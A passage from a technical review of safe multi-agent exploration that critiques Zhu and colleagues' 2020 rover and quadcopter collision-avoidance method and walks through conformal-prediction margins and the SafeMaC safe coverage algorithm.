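A 95% chance would require $c=0.95^{1/50}$, or about 0.999. A value of 0.999 is enough even if the risks aren't independent, because 50 risks of at most 0.001 add up to at most 0.05.

Most steps are much safer than the threshold requires, because no other rover is close enough to collide. In this simulation, even a rover that steers straight at another will usually miss it. Rovers collide only when they are within 0.1 m of each other, and wheel slip adds a random error with a variance of 0.1 in each direction, or a standard deviation of about 0.32 m. Two rovers that aim for the same spot therefore end up within 0.1 m of each other only about 2.5% of the time. An accurate estimate would give such a move an $lc$ of 0.975, which easily meets the threshold. More than a dozen other rovers would have to aim for that spot before the combined risk of collision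 could reach 30%.

The value 0.7 is therefore a poor guide to how safe a run will be. When rovers follow their commands precisely, it permits a 30% risk on a single move. When they slip this much, it would hardly ever block a move if the estimates were accurate, so the filter has an effect mainly because the estimates exaggerate the risk.

### Only one step ahead

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method avoids only immediate collisions and doesn't plan around the paths other agents might take. Suppose a rover drives into a dead-end canyon and another follows three cells behind. Each move deeper into the canyon has an $lc$ close to 1, because the rovers can't meet on the next step. At the end, the first rover has to turn around and drive towards the second. The return test doesn't prevent this, because it checks for a way back over the terrain without accounting for other rovers.

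They suggest simulating several steps ahead and choosing the safest option, but the number of possibilities makes this difficult. Three rovers with four moves each have over a billion possible joint sequences over five steps.

Looking one step ahead can also leave an agent stuck. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025) describes agents that rule out unsafe moves for the next step and then follow the shortest path to their goal. If another agent stops on the only shortest path, the agent behind it waits forever because it doesn't take longer routes. An improved version treats a neighbour that hasn't moved for some time as an obstacle and plans a new route.

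In 2018, Fisac and colleagues had already built a planner that looks several steps ahead. It searches for a path on which the probability that the quadcopter ever collides with the person is at most 1%. Multiplying the chances of safety at each moment would overstate the risk, because someone who is out of the way now will probably still be out of the way a moment later. Calculating the exact probability would take too long, so the planner uses the highest collision probability at any single moment.

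If the risk is 1% at each of ten moments, the total risk is between 1% and 10%, and this approximation gives 1%. Fisac and colleagues concede that the approximation is optimistic, but argue that the quadcopter can change its plan before a collision if the risk increases.

### When the other agents don't fit the model

The assumed policies all prefer moves with a high reward. But a rover sent to collect samples from low ground might always take the move that the model rates worst. No temperature makes that move the most likely one, so the best fit raises the temperatures until all four moves have a probability of 25%. If our rover considers driving to the spot where the other is heading, $lc$ is 0.75. The move passes, and the rovers collide unless a wheel slips. This can happen repeatedly, because further observations only confirm the high temperature.

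Other researchers deliberately use such flat predictions as a safeguard. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), a robot lowers its confidence in its model when a person does something unlikely, and spreads its predictions more evenly over the possible actions. This only helps if the safety threshold is strict enough. A predicted collision probability of 25% would stop the quadcopter, which has a 1% limit, but not a rover with a 30% limit.

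Fisac and colleagues tested their version on 48 recorded walks by 16 people. In one test, people walked around a coffee spill that the simulated quadcopter didn't know about. A quadcopter that adjusted its confidence stayed farther from people than those with fixed high or low confidence, and it reached its goal sooner. When people headed for a destination missing from the model, all three quadcopters kept similar distances, but the adaptive one finished several seconds sooner.

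Predictions can also fail when the other rover wants the same thing but has taken different readings. Suppose east and west have the same mean Q-value for both rovers. Rover 1 has explored the east and knows its Q-value to within 0.1, but knows the west only to within 0.6. The reverse is true for rover 2. If rover 2 follows the optimistic policy with a temperature of 0.5, it goes east with a probability of 73%, because it might still find something good there. Rover 1 predicts a probability of only 27% because it uses its own map. Even its upper bound of 55% is too low.

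The assumed policies depend only on an agent's own position, so they also can't represent agents that avoid collisions themselves, such as a rover that turns aside when another is near.

Suppose two rovers both run the 2020 algorithm and stand at opposite corners of a square. Each can move to either of the two free corners, and its other moves are so poor that it would hardly ever choose them. One free corner has a mean Q-value of 1.2 and the other 0.4, again known to within 0.3, and the temperatures are 0.5. Each rover calculates that the other will take the better corner with a probability of at most 90%, and the worse one with a probability of at most 27%. Each therefore rules out the better corner and goes to the worse one, where they collide. This could not happen in the Mars simulation, because the other 19 rovers did not try to avoid unsafe states.

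A model of mutual avoidance would help here, but the other agent might not follow that model either. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021), the robot estimates how closely a person's behaviour matches a model in which the person and robot influence each other, and adjusts its caution accordingly. On real traffic data, this made the robot's safety monitor less conservative than traditional methods.

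### Agents that react to the predictor

An accurate prediction can become wrong once rover 1 acts on it. If rover 2 has always given way to a cautious rover 1, its past moves don't show what it will do when rover 1 drives more boldly. Zhu and colleagues' method updates its estimates as new moves come in, but the estimates lag behind any change in behaviour.

Researchers have studied this problem with conformal prediction, which derives a safety margin from past prediction errors without assuming a particular policy. For each recorded run, the method takes the largest distance between the other agent's predicted and actual positions. With 99 runs and a target of 90%, the margin is the 90th smallest of these distances. If the next run comes from the same distribution, the other agent stays within this margin of its predicted position for the entire run with at least 90% probability, so there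 is no need to add up the risks of individual steps.

But the next run may come from a different distribution. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, use the example of a car and a pedestrian. The car's margin depends on how the pedestrian behaves, and the pedestrian reacts to how the car drives, which in turn depends on the margin. They start with a margin large enough to be safe and reduce it gradually. If the runs with margin $r_j$ suggest a smaller margin $q_j$, the next one is

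$$r_{j+1}=\frac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ limits how strongly a change in the margin can affect the other agent's path. In a simulation with one quadcopter flying among five others, the first margin was 8 m and the recorded errors suggested 1.31 m. With $\kappa=0.6$, the next margin was $(1.31+0.6\times8)/1.6=3.82$ m, and after several more rounds it settled at about 1 m.

In the simulation with the pedestrian, the corrected margins met the 90% target in every round. When the car adopted each newly measured margin without the correction, the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed within it fell almost to zero in the early rounds. The quadcopters never collided under any of the rules. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other five hardly changing their behaviour, because they had been trained together to avoid collisions. The prediction problem is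 therefore much milder among agents that have learned to expect caution from each other than among agents with no experience of each other.

The guarantee depends on $\kappa$ being large enough, which requires a known limit on how sharply the other agents can react. The proof that the margin converges also requires $\kappa$ to be below one third, so it doesn't cover the quadcopter test.

A simpler approach is to keep measuring and updating until nothing changes. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, prove that this process converges if each change in the margin causes a smaller change in the next one. Their safety guarantee covers only the final stable state, not the earlier rounds. In simulations with two and three agents, their method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other methods based on conformal prediction.

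In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026), robots on a team calculate the margins by exchanging messages with their neighbours. The method treats a whole mission as a single observation because the errors of robots that react to one another aren't independent. The user can specify how many robots may exceed their limits, for example one out of five. The team could not include the unfamiliar agents in the Mars simulation, because they neither communicate nor run the same algorithm.

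In *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) instead adjust the margins while the robot is operating. Their planner uses them to build shields that block unsafe actions. It handled up to hundreds of moving agents in tests with recorded pedestrian movements.

All these methods need data on how the other agents move, and the corrected margins for the car took 1,000 runs per round. The rovers would have to collect such data on ground where a single wrong move may strand them. None of the methods based on conformal prediction has to learn at the same time which ground is safe.

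## 2020: what the method's proofs and experiments show

A rover using the 2020 method predicts what the other rovers will do from Q-values that it calculates on its own map, so its predictions can be no better than those Q-values. Zhu and colleagues prove three theorems about the method, two on the accuracy of the Q-values and one on running time. They also test it in two simulations, one with Mars rovers and one with quadcopters.

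### When the Q-values lie within their bounds

According to the first theorem, the true Q-value of an action lies between $Q^l$ and $Q^u$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof starts from a result that SafeMDP also relies on. If $\beta$ is large enough, the true reward lies within its confidence bounds at every place and every step with probability at least $1-\delta$. A Q-value is a discounted sum of expected rewards, so the bounds on the rewards can be summed in the same way to bound the Q-value. For example, if every true reward is 1, with bounds of 0.8 and 1.3, and the discount factor is 0.9, then the true Q-value is 10 and its bounds are 8 and 13.

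The best route may differ depending on whether the rover uses the lower bounds, the true rewards or the upper bounds. This does no harm, because the highest route value under the upper bounds is at least the true value of the best route, and the route chosen under the lower bounds is worth at least its estimated value.

One of the theorem's three conditions is that $\beta$ follows SafeMDP's formula. Turchetta and colleagues multiply the standard deviation by $\sqrt{\beta}$, but Zhu and colleagues multiply it by $\beta$, so the latter's bounds are still valid but much wider. With the numbers that gave SafeMDP a multiplier of 668, Zhu and colleagues' multiplier is about 446,000.

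The formula also requires measurement errors that never exceed a fixed size. Errors in the MDP-MA are Gaussian and have no upper limit, so strictly speaking the theorem does not apply to the model it was written for. This gap looks easy to repair, because Prajapat and colleagues also assume Gaussian errors and use the newer, much smaller multiplier that GoOSE uses.

Another condition is that the Q-function can take any shape and that learning has converged. The experiments use neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 units as Q-functions. The GP changes after every reading, so the networks would have to converge again before every move, but the running-time proof allows only a constant amount of work for updating them.

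The remaining condition, that the rover must have visited the states the other rover visited, is the hardest to meet. In a continuous space with random slips, two rovers practically never stop at exactly the same point, so "visited" can at best mean "been close to". Even that is a problem in the Mars test, where the other rovers do not avoid low ground and the rover would have to follow them into the hollows to meet the condition.

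The proof does not use this condition. The bounds on the reward hold everywhere, though they are wide at places the rover has not visited. The true Q-value therefore lies within its bounds no matter where the other rover has been.

Even where the condition holds, rovers with different readings can mispredict each other. If rover 1 has been everywhere rover 2 has been and has also taken many measurements of a plateau that rover 2 has not measured, rover 2 will act on the prior mean for the plateau, a value that rover 1's measurements may have ruled out.

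### How wide the bounds can be

Bounds that contain the true value are of little use if they are very wide. The second theorem limits their width:

$$Q^u(s,a)-Q^l(s,a)\le\frac{2\beta\,\sigma_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest standard deviation of the reward anywhere on the map and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

To derive this, let $D$ be the largest gap between $Q^u$ and $Q^l$ for any state and action. The gap has two sources. The upper and lower bounds on the next reward differ by at most $2\beta\sigma_{\max}$. The values of the best continuation differ by at most $D$, and they count only $\gamma$ times as much because they lie one step later. Therefore

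$$D\le 2\beta\,\sigma_{\max}+\gamma D,$$

and solving for $D$ gives the theorem. Zhu and colleagues reach the same result by adding up the gaps step by step, $2\beta\sigma_{\max}(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)$.

With $\beta=2$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\sigma_{\max}=0.015$, the width is at most 0.6, as in the earlier illustration of the predictions, where the rover knew the Q-values to within 0.3. With $\gamma=0.99$, the limit rises to 6. With $\gamma=0.9$ and the $\beta$ of 446,000 that the first theorem requires in the example above, the limit is about 134,000. Bounds narrow enough to predict anything are therefore much narrower than those the proof covers.

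For smaller values of $\beta$, Zhu and colleagues suggest looking up the probability in a table of the normal distribution, since the bounds cover at least $\beta$ standard deviations on either side of the mean. For $\beta=2$, this gives about 95%, but that figure applies to a single Q-value. A rover that predicts 19 others, each with four possible moves, relies on 76 Q-values at every step.

Safe exploration also keeps $\sigma_{\max}$ high. A rover that avoids dangerous ground takes no readings there, so part of the map may remain uncertain however long it explores. This makes the Q-values of safe places uncertain too, because an optimistic rover might head for the unmeasured ground. The reward of ground ten moves away still counts at $0.9^{9}$, or 39%, of its full weight.

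### Running time, and whose readings count

The third theorem states that the method's running time at step $t$ grows no faster than

$$|S_v|^3+|\mathcal A|+Nt,$$

where $|S_v|$ is the number of visited states, $|\mathcal A|$ the number of moves and $N$ the number of agents. The first term comes from updating the GP, the second from choosing a move, and the third from fitting the other agents' policies to everything they have done so far. With approximate GPs, the first term becomes $|S_v|$ or disappears. This is a real advantage over a central controller, which would have to consider $4^{20}$, or about a trillion, joint moves for 20 rovers.

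The proof defines $S_v$ as the states visited by any agent, but in the model each agent receives only its own rewards, and the printed algorithm updates the GP with those alone. With 20 rovers, the group has 20 times as many readings as any one rover, so the cubes of the two counts differ by a factor of 8,000. The theorem remains true because it only overstates the computation, but it would describe the algorithm better if the rovers pooled their readings. Pooling would also remove the problem with the plateau, because all the rovers would have the same map.

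The proof also does not count the computation needed to find the returnable states or to calculate $lc$, the estimated probability of avoiding $U$. If the map has 100 cells, 19 other rovers can occupy it in $10^{38}$ ways, too many to list. A program can sample some of these combinations, or count only collisions that involve its own rover, but either approach requires a separate argument that the estimate is accurate enough.

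### What the theorems leave out

None of the three theorems limits the probability of entering $U$. A proof of such a limit would have to show that the estimated temperatures and $\epsilon$ are close to the true ones, and that the upper bounds on the other agents' moves cover every case the Q-value bounds allow. Zhu and colleagues prove neither, and the earlier example in which both Q-values could be 0.7 shows that the second is false.

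No theorem guarantees individual safety either. Zhu and colleagues describe $\delta$ as the probability that an agent visits individually unsafe states, but their proofs use it only as the probability that the confidence bounds are wrong. These probabilities differ because the filter averages over possible next states. For example, the rover on the ledge had a 10% chance of sliding into a hollow even if all its bounds were correct.

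The theorems also don't guarantee complete exploration. SafeMDP will eventually find every state that it can certify as safe to the required accuracy, but the 2020 method might keep revisiting the same few states forever without contradicting its theorems.

In 2022, Prajapat and colleagues reviewed work on unknown but smooth constraints that must hold at all times. They found only one earlier study with several agents, *Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes*, and remarked that it had a different objective and did not establish safety guarantees. The criticism is correct, though Zhu and colleagues had not claimed to establish them. They describe their theoretical result as a guarantee on the estimated Q-functions, and their aim as being safe more often than existing algorithms.

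### Twenty rovers on a small patch of Mars

The experiments therefore test whether the method is safer in practice. The first uses a real elevation map of a 100 m² square region of Mars. One of the 20 rovers runs the method. The other 19 are $\epsilon$-greedy Q-learners with randomly chosen $\epsilon$, and they do not try to avoid unsafe states. The threshold $h$ is −0.5, $\tau$ is 1 and $c$ is 0.7. Each experiment consists of 10 runs from random safe starting positions, with 20 episodes of 50 steps per run.

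In the exploitation test, the rover tries to collect as much reward as possible, and the reward is altitude. In the exploration test, it heads for the place where its GP is most uncertain. Zhu and colleagues compare their method with four others:

| Method | How it deals with other rovers | How it deals with danger | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 method | fits a policy to each | filters moves | both |
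| Naïve Q-Agent | assumes they move at random | rules out moves | exploitation |
| Bayesian Q-Agent | keeps a belief about their policies on a grid | loses reward in unsafe states | exploitation |
| Safe Q-Agent | learns Q-values for all rovers' positions together | loses reward in unsafe states | exploitation |
| Single Safe MDP Agent | ignores them | filters moves for individual safety only | exploration |

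In the exploitation test, the 2020 method was the safest and collected the most reward. The two methods with reward penalties for unsafe states were safer than the naïve one. Zhu and colleagues think the penalties kept these two from learning how to earn reward, and that the naïve method earned little because it avoided too many routes. The reward totals exclude the penalties, so the comparison is fair in this respect.

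In the exploration test, the 2020 method was much safer than the single-agent explorer but visited slightly fewer new states. The paper attributes the difference to a more cautious rover having fewer moves to choose from. It plots the results as curves with standard errors, but the text doesn't give accident rates.

The exploration test is the more informative one. The single-agent explorer uses the same individual filter and lacks only the part that deals with other rovers, so the difference in safety shows that taking them into account helps, though it slightly reduces exploration. A simple rule, such as staying away from the nearest rover, might work as well, so the test doesn't show that a rover has to estimate temperatures and Q-values to get this benefit. The naïve method is the closest to such a rule, but only the other test included it.

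In the exploitation test, reward and individual safety are the same quantity. A rover that learns to climb will leave the low ground even without a safety filter, so its high reward and its individual safety are one success.

The competing methods were also at a disadvantage, so Safe Q-Agent's poor performance is unsurprising. It has only 1,000 steps per run to learn from the positions of 20 rovers, which are 40 numbers. It also learns what is dangerous from penalties, whereas the 2020 method receives the threshold and the set $U$ in advance.

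All 19 opponents also behave as the method assumes, since an $\epsilon$-greedy policy is a limiting case of the policies the method can fit. The test therefore doesn't show how well the method works when other rovers have different goals or try to avoid collisions themselves.

Ten runs are enough to detect a large difference between methods but not to establish that a method is safe. Even if a rover had no accident in ten independent runs, its true accident rate could be as high as 26% per run at the 95% confidence level.

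### Did the filters do the work?

Zhu and colleagues do not report how often each filter blocked a move, or how often no move passed and the rover took the move with the lowest estimated collision risk. They also don't give values for $\beta$ or the discount factor. The following calculations are not in their paper, but they show how the method would behave with the settings the paper does give.

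If 19 rovers are spread evenly over 100 m², the chance that at least one is within the 0.1 m collision distance of a given rover is about 0.6% at any step. A rover that ignored the others would collide in about a quarter of 50-step episodes. If all the rovers crowded onto 10 m² of high ground, the risk would rise to about 6% per step, and the rover would collide in about 95% of episodes. Collisions are therefore likely enough for the test to distinguish careful rovers from careless ones, especially if the rovers seek out the same peaks.

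The joint-safety threshold is another matter. If two rovers aim at the same point and each misses it by a Gaussian error with variance $v$ in each direction, they come within a distance $m$ of each other with probability

$$1-e^{-m^2/(4v)}.$$

For $m=0.1$ and $v=0.1$, this is the 2.5% mentioned earlier, far below the filter's 30% limit. If the 0.1 in the paper is a standard deviation rather than a variance, then $v=0.01$ and the probability is 22%. With accurate estimates, one other rover would still not block a move, but two aiming at the same point would, because their combined risk is over 35%.

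However, the estimates are far from accurate. The GP's prior and its assumed measurement noise both have a standard deviation of 10, so after $n$ readings the standard deviation at any place is at least $10/\sqrt{n+1}$, even if the rover took all the readings there. This bound is 1.4 after one episode and 0.32 after all 20. By comparison, the colour scale on the terrain maps runs only from −0.6 to 0.6.

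With $\beta=2$, the lower bound after the first episode is at least 2.8 below the mean. Ground with an estimated altitude of 0.6 would then have a lower bound of −2.2 or less, which is below the threshold of −0.5. The individual filter would therefore block every move over ground estimated at 0.6 or less until at least the seventh episode. If the two values of 10 are variances, the rover could move over its highest ground by the end of the first episode. The program may also have fitted these settings to the readings, as GP software often does.

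The same uncertainty affects the predictions. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\beta=2$, the Q-values after 20 episodes would still be uncertain by at least 6.3 in either direction, although the true values can only lie between −6 and 6. The rover could rule out almost none of a greedy opponent's moves. For an opponent with $\epsilon=0.5$, the upper bound on the probability of each of the four moves would be about 0.63, for a total of 2.5.

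Since $lc$ multiplies these totals over all the other rovers, the formula would inflate the risk of a collision with one rover by a factor of $2.5^{18}$, or about 15 million. Two rovers that aim at points 2 m apart have about a one-in-a-million chance of colliding, but the formula would put their risk far above the 30% limit, so the joint filter would block nearly everything.

At $\tau=1$, no action can pass the return test as printed, even with better estimates. A rover that followed the printed algorithm would therefore fall back on the lowest-risk move at every step.

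A rover that only minimised collision risk would have little opportunity to pursue a reward, yet the reward in the exploitation test rose from episode to episode. The program may therefore have differed from the printed algorithm. Alternatively, its estimates of $lc$ may have been so coarse that several moves often tied for the lowest risk, in which case the algorithm uses the objective to choose among them. The results show that some version of the method was safer than its competitors, but not which part made it safer. Turchetta and colleagues had tested SafeMDP with individual parts removed, and a similar test here would have identified that part.

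### Two quadcopters and one parcel

The second experiment tests the opposite joint danger, that of agents moving too far apart. Two quadcopters carry an item to a destination at $(2,2,2)$, starting from $(0.5,0,0)$ and $(-0.5,0,0)$. They lose the item if they are more than 3 units apart. Each can move 0.1 units in one of six directions. One runs the method under test, and the other is an $\epsilon$-greedy Q-learner with $\epsilon=0.1$.

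Zhu and colleagues ran this experiment 10 times with 100 episodes each. An episode ended when the quadcopters violated a safety constraint, or after 100 steps. They compared the 2020 method only with Safe Q-Agent, because none of the other competitors was designed for both kinds of safety. Both methods earned more reward as they gained experience, but the 2020 method earned clearly more in total and took clearly more safe steps.

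These two measures may overlap. The reward is the normalised negative distance to the destination. If normalising makes it positive, a pair that stays together longer automatically gets a higher total. If it stays negative, every extra step lowers the total, so a higher total would be separate evidence that the quadcopters flew closer to the destination. The paper doesn't specify whether the normalised reward is positive or negative.

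The individual filter probably had little effect, because the threshold is −8 and both quadcopters start less than 4 units from the destination. If the reward is the negative distance, only places more than 8 units from the destination are unsafe, and if the reward lies between −1 and 0, no place is unsafe.

The size of the position errors matters even more here than for the rovers. Their stated variance is 0.1 in each direction, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.32, three times the length of a move. Two quadcopters that always chose the same move would drift apart, and their root-mean-square distance would reach 3 units after about 13 steps:

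$$\sqrt{1+0.6\times 13}\approx 3.$$

Without errors, the shorter of the two flights takes 55 moves. Each quadcopter can correct only 0.1 units per move, so few pairs would arrive together with either method. If 0.1 is the standard deviation, the same drift takes about 133 steps, which is longer than an episode, and the task becomes feasible. Anyone comparing the two methods needs to know which error size is correct, because with the larger errors much of the result would depend on luck.

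### Limitations and open questions

Zhu and colleagues list the one-step horizon and the shared reward function among the method's limitations. For agents with different rewards, the paper suggests learning the others' rewards or policies directly. It acknowledges elsewhere that this would be much harder, because without assumptions about the reward, an agent can learn the others' policies only by repeatedly observing every possible combination of states. Zhu and colleagues also suggest using learning algorithms other than GPs to model other agents, and call for real-world experiments.

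They hope to extend the method to people. An underwater robot could assist a diver, for instance, with running out of oxygen as a jointly unsafe state. The current model could represent this only if the diver's oxygen supply were part of the state and the robot knew how it changes. Because the transitions factorise, the robot's actions also could not affect the oxygen supply, so the model could not represent a robot that brings the diver a fresh tank.

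The results are difficult to check independently. Zhu and colleagues link only to a video of the quadcopters, whereas Turchetta and colleagues and Prajapat and colleagues both published their code. Prajapat and colleagues did not include the 2020 method in their experiments. Anyone repeating the rover test would have to guess the discount factor, the size of the penalties and $\beta$, and decide whether a move has to reach the return threshold or exceed it.

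## 2022 to 2025: teams that share measurements and are proved safe

The 2020 method has no proof that its rovers stay safe, and each rover has to map the terrain from its own readings. In 2022, Prajapat and colleagues proved that a team can explore unknown ground safely. Their agents pool all their measurements and follow a common plan, so no agent has to guess what the others will do. The agents' task is also different, since they have to spread out.

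### The coverage problem

In the coverage problem, $N$ agents choose positions from which they can together observe as much as possible of something that is spread unevenly over a map. In the gorilla example, a drone at position $x^i$ sees a region $D^i$ around it, usually a disc. If $\rho(v)$ is the density of nests in cell $v$ and $|V|$ is the number of cells, a set of positions $X$ has the coverage

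$$F(X)=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \sum_{v\in D^{i-}}\rho(v).$$

Here $D^{i-}$ is the part of drone $i$'s disc outside the discs of drones 1 to $i-1$, so nests under two discs count once. But in an MDP-MA, two rovers near the same peak both collect its full altitude.

The drones know neither the density $\rho$ nor the safety function $q$, which must be at least 0 at every location they visit. Cells under a disc count towards coverage only if the drones can safely reach them, because a drone should be able to go there and take a measurement if necessary.

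Finding the best placement of the drones is NP-hard in general, even if both functions are known. Three drones on a map of 900 cells have about 121 million possible placements, and ten drones have about $10^{23}$.

### Why placing one drone at a time works well

Suppose twelve nests lie along a valley. One disc covers the six western nests, another covers the six eastern nests, and a middle disc covers four from each side. The middle disc adds eight nests if it is placed first, four if the western disc is already there, and none if both other discs are.

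A function with such diminishing returns is submodular. Formally, for any sets of positions $A\subseteq B$ and any position $v$ outside $B$,

$$F(A\cup\{v\})-F(A)\ \ge\ F(B\cup\{v\})-F(B).$$

The greedy algorithm places one drone at a time, each where it covers the most new nests. With two drones, it first picks the middle disc, which covers eight nests to each side disc's six, and then either side disc, which adds two more. These cover ten nests, while the best placement covers all twelve.

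Submodularity limits how far greedy placement can fall short of the optimum. Adding all $N$ positions of the best placement to the current one would close the gap to the optimum, so at least one of them alone would close at least $1/N$ of it. The greedy choice closes at least as much. After $N$ drones, at most $(1-1/N)^N$ of the original gap remains, which is less than $1/e$, or about 37%. Greedy coverage is therefore at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the optimum, and at least 70% for three drones. Guaranteeing a better fraction than $1-1/e$ for teams of any size is NP-hard, though the greedy algorithm often does much better than its worst case.

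### Learning the density

Prajapat and colleagues first solved the problem without a safety constraint, using an algorithm called MaCOpt. It models the density with a GP and runs the greedy algorithm on the upper confidence bound, so it sends drones to places that seem to have many nests or have not been measured well.

In MaCOpt, each drone then measures the cell with the most uncertain density in its own share of the covered area. The drones don't simply measure the centre of each disc, because coverage depends on every cell under the disc. Once the density at the centre is well known, another reading there changes almost nothing, and the greedy algorithm may keep choosing the same placement. MaCOpt stops when the largest uncertainty in each drone's share, added over all drones, is at most $\varepsilon_\rho$.

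In a simulation of a sunny day over the gorilla sanctuary, where every cell was safe, the version that measures at disc centres got stuck in a local optimum. MaCOpt reached up to 25% higher coverage.

### SafeMaC step by step

SafeMaC combines MaCOpt with the goal-directed exploration of GoOSE. Each drone has its own pessimistic set of certified cells and its own optimistic set of cells that might still be certified. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

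1. It groups drones that could reach each other through cells in their optimistic or pessimistic sets, and runs the greedy algorithm on the density's upper bound within each group's region.
2. If the density under the chosen discs is still too uncertain, each drone's goal is the cell in its share with the most uncertain density. Otherwise, its goal is the cell under its disc with the most uncertain safety value, among those it cannot yet classify.
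3. If a drone's goal is uncertified, the drone measures $q$ at a safe cell where a good reading could extend the certified set towards the goal. If the new readings change the region available to a group, the greedy algorithm places that group's discs again.
4. Once all the goals are certified, the drones fly there and measure the density.
5. The algorithm stops when the density under the discs is known accurately enough and no cell under them is still unclassified.

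Suppose the most promising disc lies beyond a bank of cloud. As in GoOSE, the drone measures along the near edge of the cloud until it certifies a way through or has to give up that goal. It can leave cloud unexplored where there is no promising disc nearby.

Grouping matters if a storm divides the map. With two drones west of it and one east, the western pair can't help in the east, even if most nests are there. Each group therefore maximises coverage on its own side.

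A user can ask for an interim placement before the algorithm stops. SafeMaC then considers only certified positions and rates them by the coverage they would provide if the density were at its lower bound and all uncertified cells were unsafe.

### What pooling adds

All drones feed their readings into the same two GPs, one for density and one for safety. In the earlier example, where the kernel has length scale 1, the noise variance is 0.01 and $\beta=2$, a drone may travel up to about 0.46 from a single reading of 1. If two drones are a distance of 1 apart and each has a reading of 1 at its own position, either reading alone gives a lower bound of −0.08 at the midpoint, so neither drone may go there. With both readings, the standard deviation at the midpoint falls from 0.48 to 0.19 and the lower bound rises to 0.71, so the drones may travel anywhere on the stretch between them.

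After $t$ rounds the team has up to $Nt$ pooled readings of a function, so the theory uses GoOSE's multiplier for the confidence bounds, with the information capacity $\gamma_{Nt}$ in place of $\gamma_t$. For the squared-exponential kernel on a two-dimensional map, the information capacity of $n$ readings grows roughly as $(\log n)^3$. Three drones have 300 readings after 100 rounds, but their information capacity is only about 1.9 times that of one drone with 100, because many of the readings give similar information.

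### The theorem

The theorem assumes a safe starting position for each drone, a Lipschitz constant for $q$, and bounds on the kernel norms of $q$ and $\rho$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every location on every drone's path is then safe. With the same probability, SafeMaC finishes after a limited number of rounds with a coverage of at least

$$\left(1-\frac1e\right)F^\star-\varepsilon_\rho,$$

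where $F^\star$ is the best coverage from positions that the drones could certify and reach if they knew $q$ to within $\varepsilon_q$. Prajapat and colleagues call the result the first of its kind.

The limit on the number of rounds is the sum of two terms, $t^\star_\rho$ for the density and $t^\star_q$ for the constraint. The second comes from the same inequality as SafeMDP's limit on measurements, with the newer multiplier and the pooled information capacity. The first is the smallest number that satisfies

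$$\frac{t^\star_\rho}{\beta\gamma}\ge\frac{8C_D^2N^2}{\log(1+N\sigma^{-2})\,\varepsilon_\rho^2},$$

where $C_D$ is the largest fraction of the map that one disc covers and $\beta$ is the square of the multiplier. Both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ depend on the $Nt$ pooled readings.

As an example, three drones operate on 900 safe cells, with discs of 61 cells each, a noise variance of 0.001, accuracies of 0.1, $\delta=0.05$, kernel norms of at most 1 and an information capacity of 10. Learning the density then takes at most about 90 rounds, while learning the constraint takes at most about 2.3 million. The bound for the density is small because the drones only have to learn the density under a few discs, whereas in the worst case they have to learn which cells are safe across the whole region.

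Neither limit falls as the team grows. A larger $N$ increases $\gamma_{Nt}$ and therefore $t^\star_q$, so the theorem doesn't prove that three drones map the safe region faster than one. No proof could show this in every case, because only one drone may be able to reach unclassified ground. The two readings above show that pooling can help a lot, but the benefit depends on the map.

### Three drones on 900 cells

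Prajapat and colleagues tested SafeMaC with three drones on a 30 by 30 grid. Each drone's disc contains all cells the drone can reach within five steps. If drones can move in four directions, each disc has 61 cells, so the team can cover at most about 20% of the map.

The tests used three environments. In the first, both the density and the constraint were random draws from a GP. In the second, the map contained solid blocks, and drones measured their distance $d$ to the nearest block. The constraint was

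$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.5d}}-0.5,$$

which is 0 at the surface of a block and levels off further away. The third simulated the Kagwene Gorilla Sanctuary, with a density fitted to real nest counts and cloud data as a proxy for bad weather.

The comparison also included a two-stage method, following Wachi and Sui, that explores the whole safely reachable region before it optimises coverage. The other method, PassiveMaC, runs MaCOpt only within certified cells. It records safety values along the way but never visits a cell just to learn about safety.

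Across 50 instances of each environment, SafeMaC on average reached about the same coverage as the two-stage method and was up to 50% more sample-efficient. PassiveMaC finished quickly but with much lower coverage. If the best known nests are in the middle of the certified area, PassiveMaC's objective does not direct agents to the edge, and only readings near the edge can extend the area.

The program used a fixed multiplier of 3, as in the GoOSE experiments. This is less than the theorem requires in the first environment. The multiplier has to be at least as large as the kernel norm, which is about $\sqrt{900}=30$ for a random draw from a GP on 900 cells. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the search strategy than for the proof.

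Prajapat and colleagues also ran the algorithm with up to 15 drones and on larger maps. The greedy step takes time proportional to the number of drones, but the time needed to update the GPs grows with the cube of the number of pooled readings.

### Collisions are outside the theorem

The constraint $q$ applies to one location at a time. If two drones enter the same safe cell and crash, $q$ is at least 0 for both, so the crash does not violate the theorem's safety guarantee. SafeMaC has no equivalent of the 2020 model's jointly unsafe set $U$.

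The coverage objective keeps the drones apart to some extent. Their shares of the covered area don't overlap, so no two drones in a group go to the same cell to measure density, though their routes may cross. When they explore the constraint, each drone chooses its own measuring point, and the algorithm doesn't stop two drones with nearby goals from choosing the same one.

Collision avoidance should be easier to add here than for the rovers, because each move has exactly one known outcome and all the drones belong to one team. A planner could schedule their routes without predicting anything, though it would still have to keep narrow passages clear so that every drone can get back.

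The guarantee also requires the drones to have identical, known and deterministic dynamics, so it does not cover a gust that carries a drone into the next cell. The drones have to wait for one another before each new round. Something must collect all the readings and place the discs in order, because drone 3's best position depends on where drones 1 and 2 are going. Prajapat and colleagues mention that the algorithm chooses informative destinations but not informative routes.

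### Counting the losses on the way

SafeMaC's theory doesn't penalise long journeys, because MaCOpt's regret counts only the coverage at the chosen destinations. A team can score well even if it spends most of its time flying between good positions. *Multi-Agent Coverage Control with Transient Behavior Consideration* (Zhang, Ma and Li, 2024) counts coverage at every step, including the steps between destinations.

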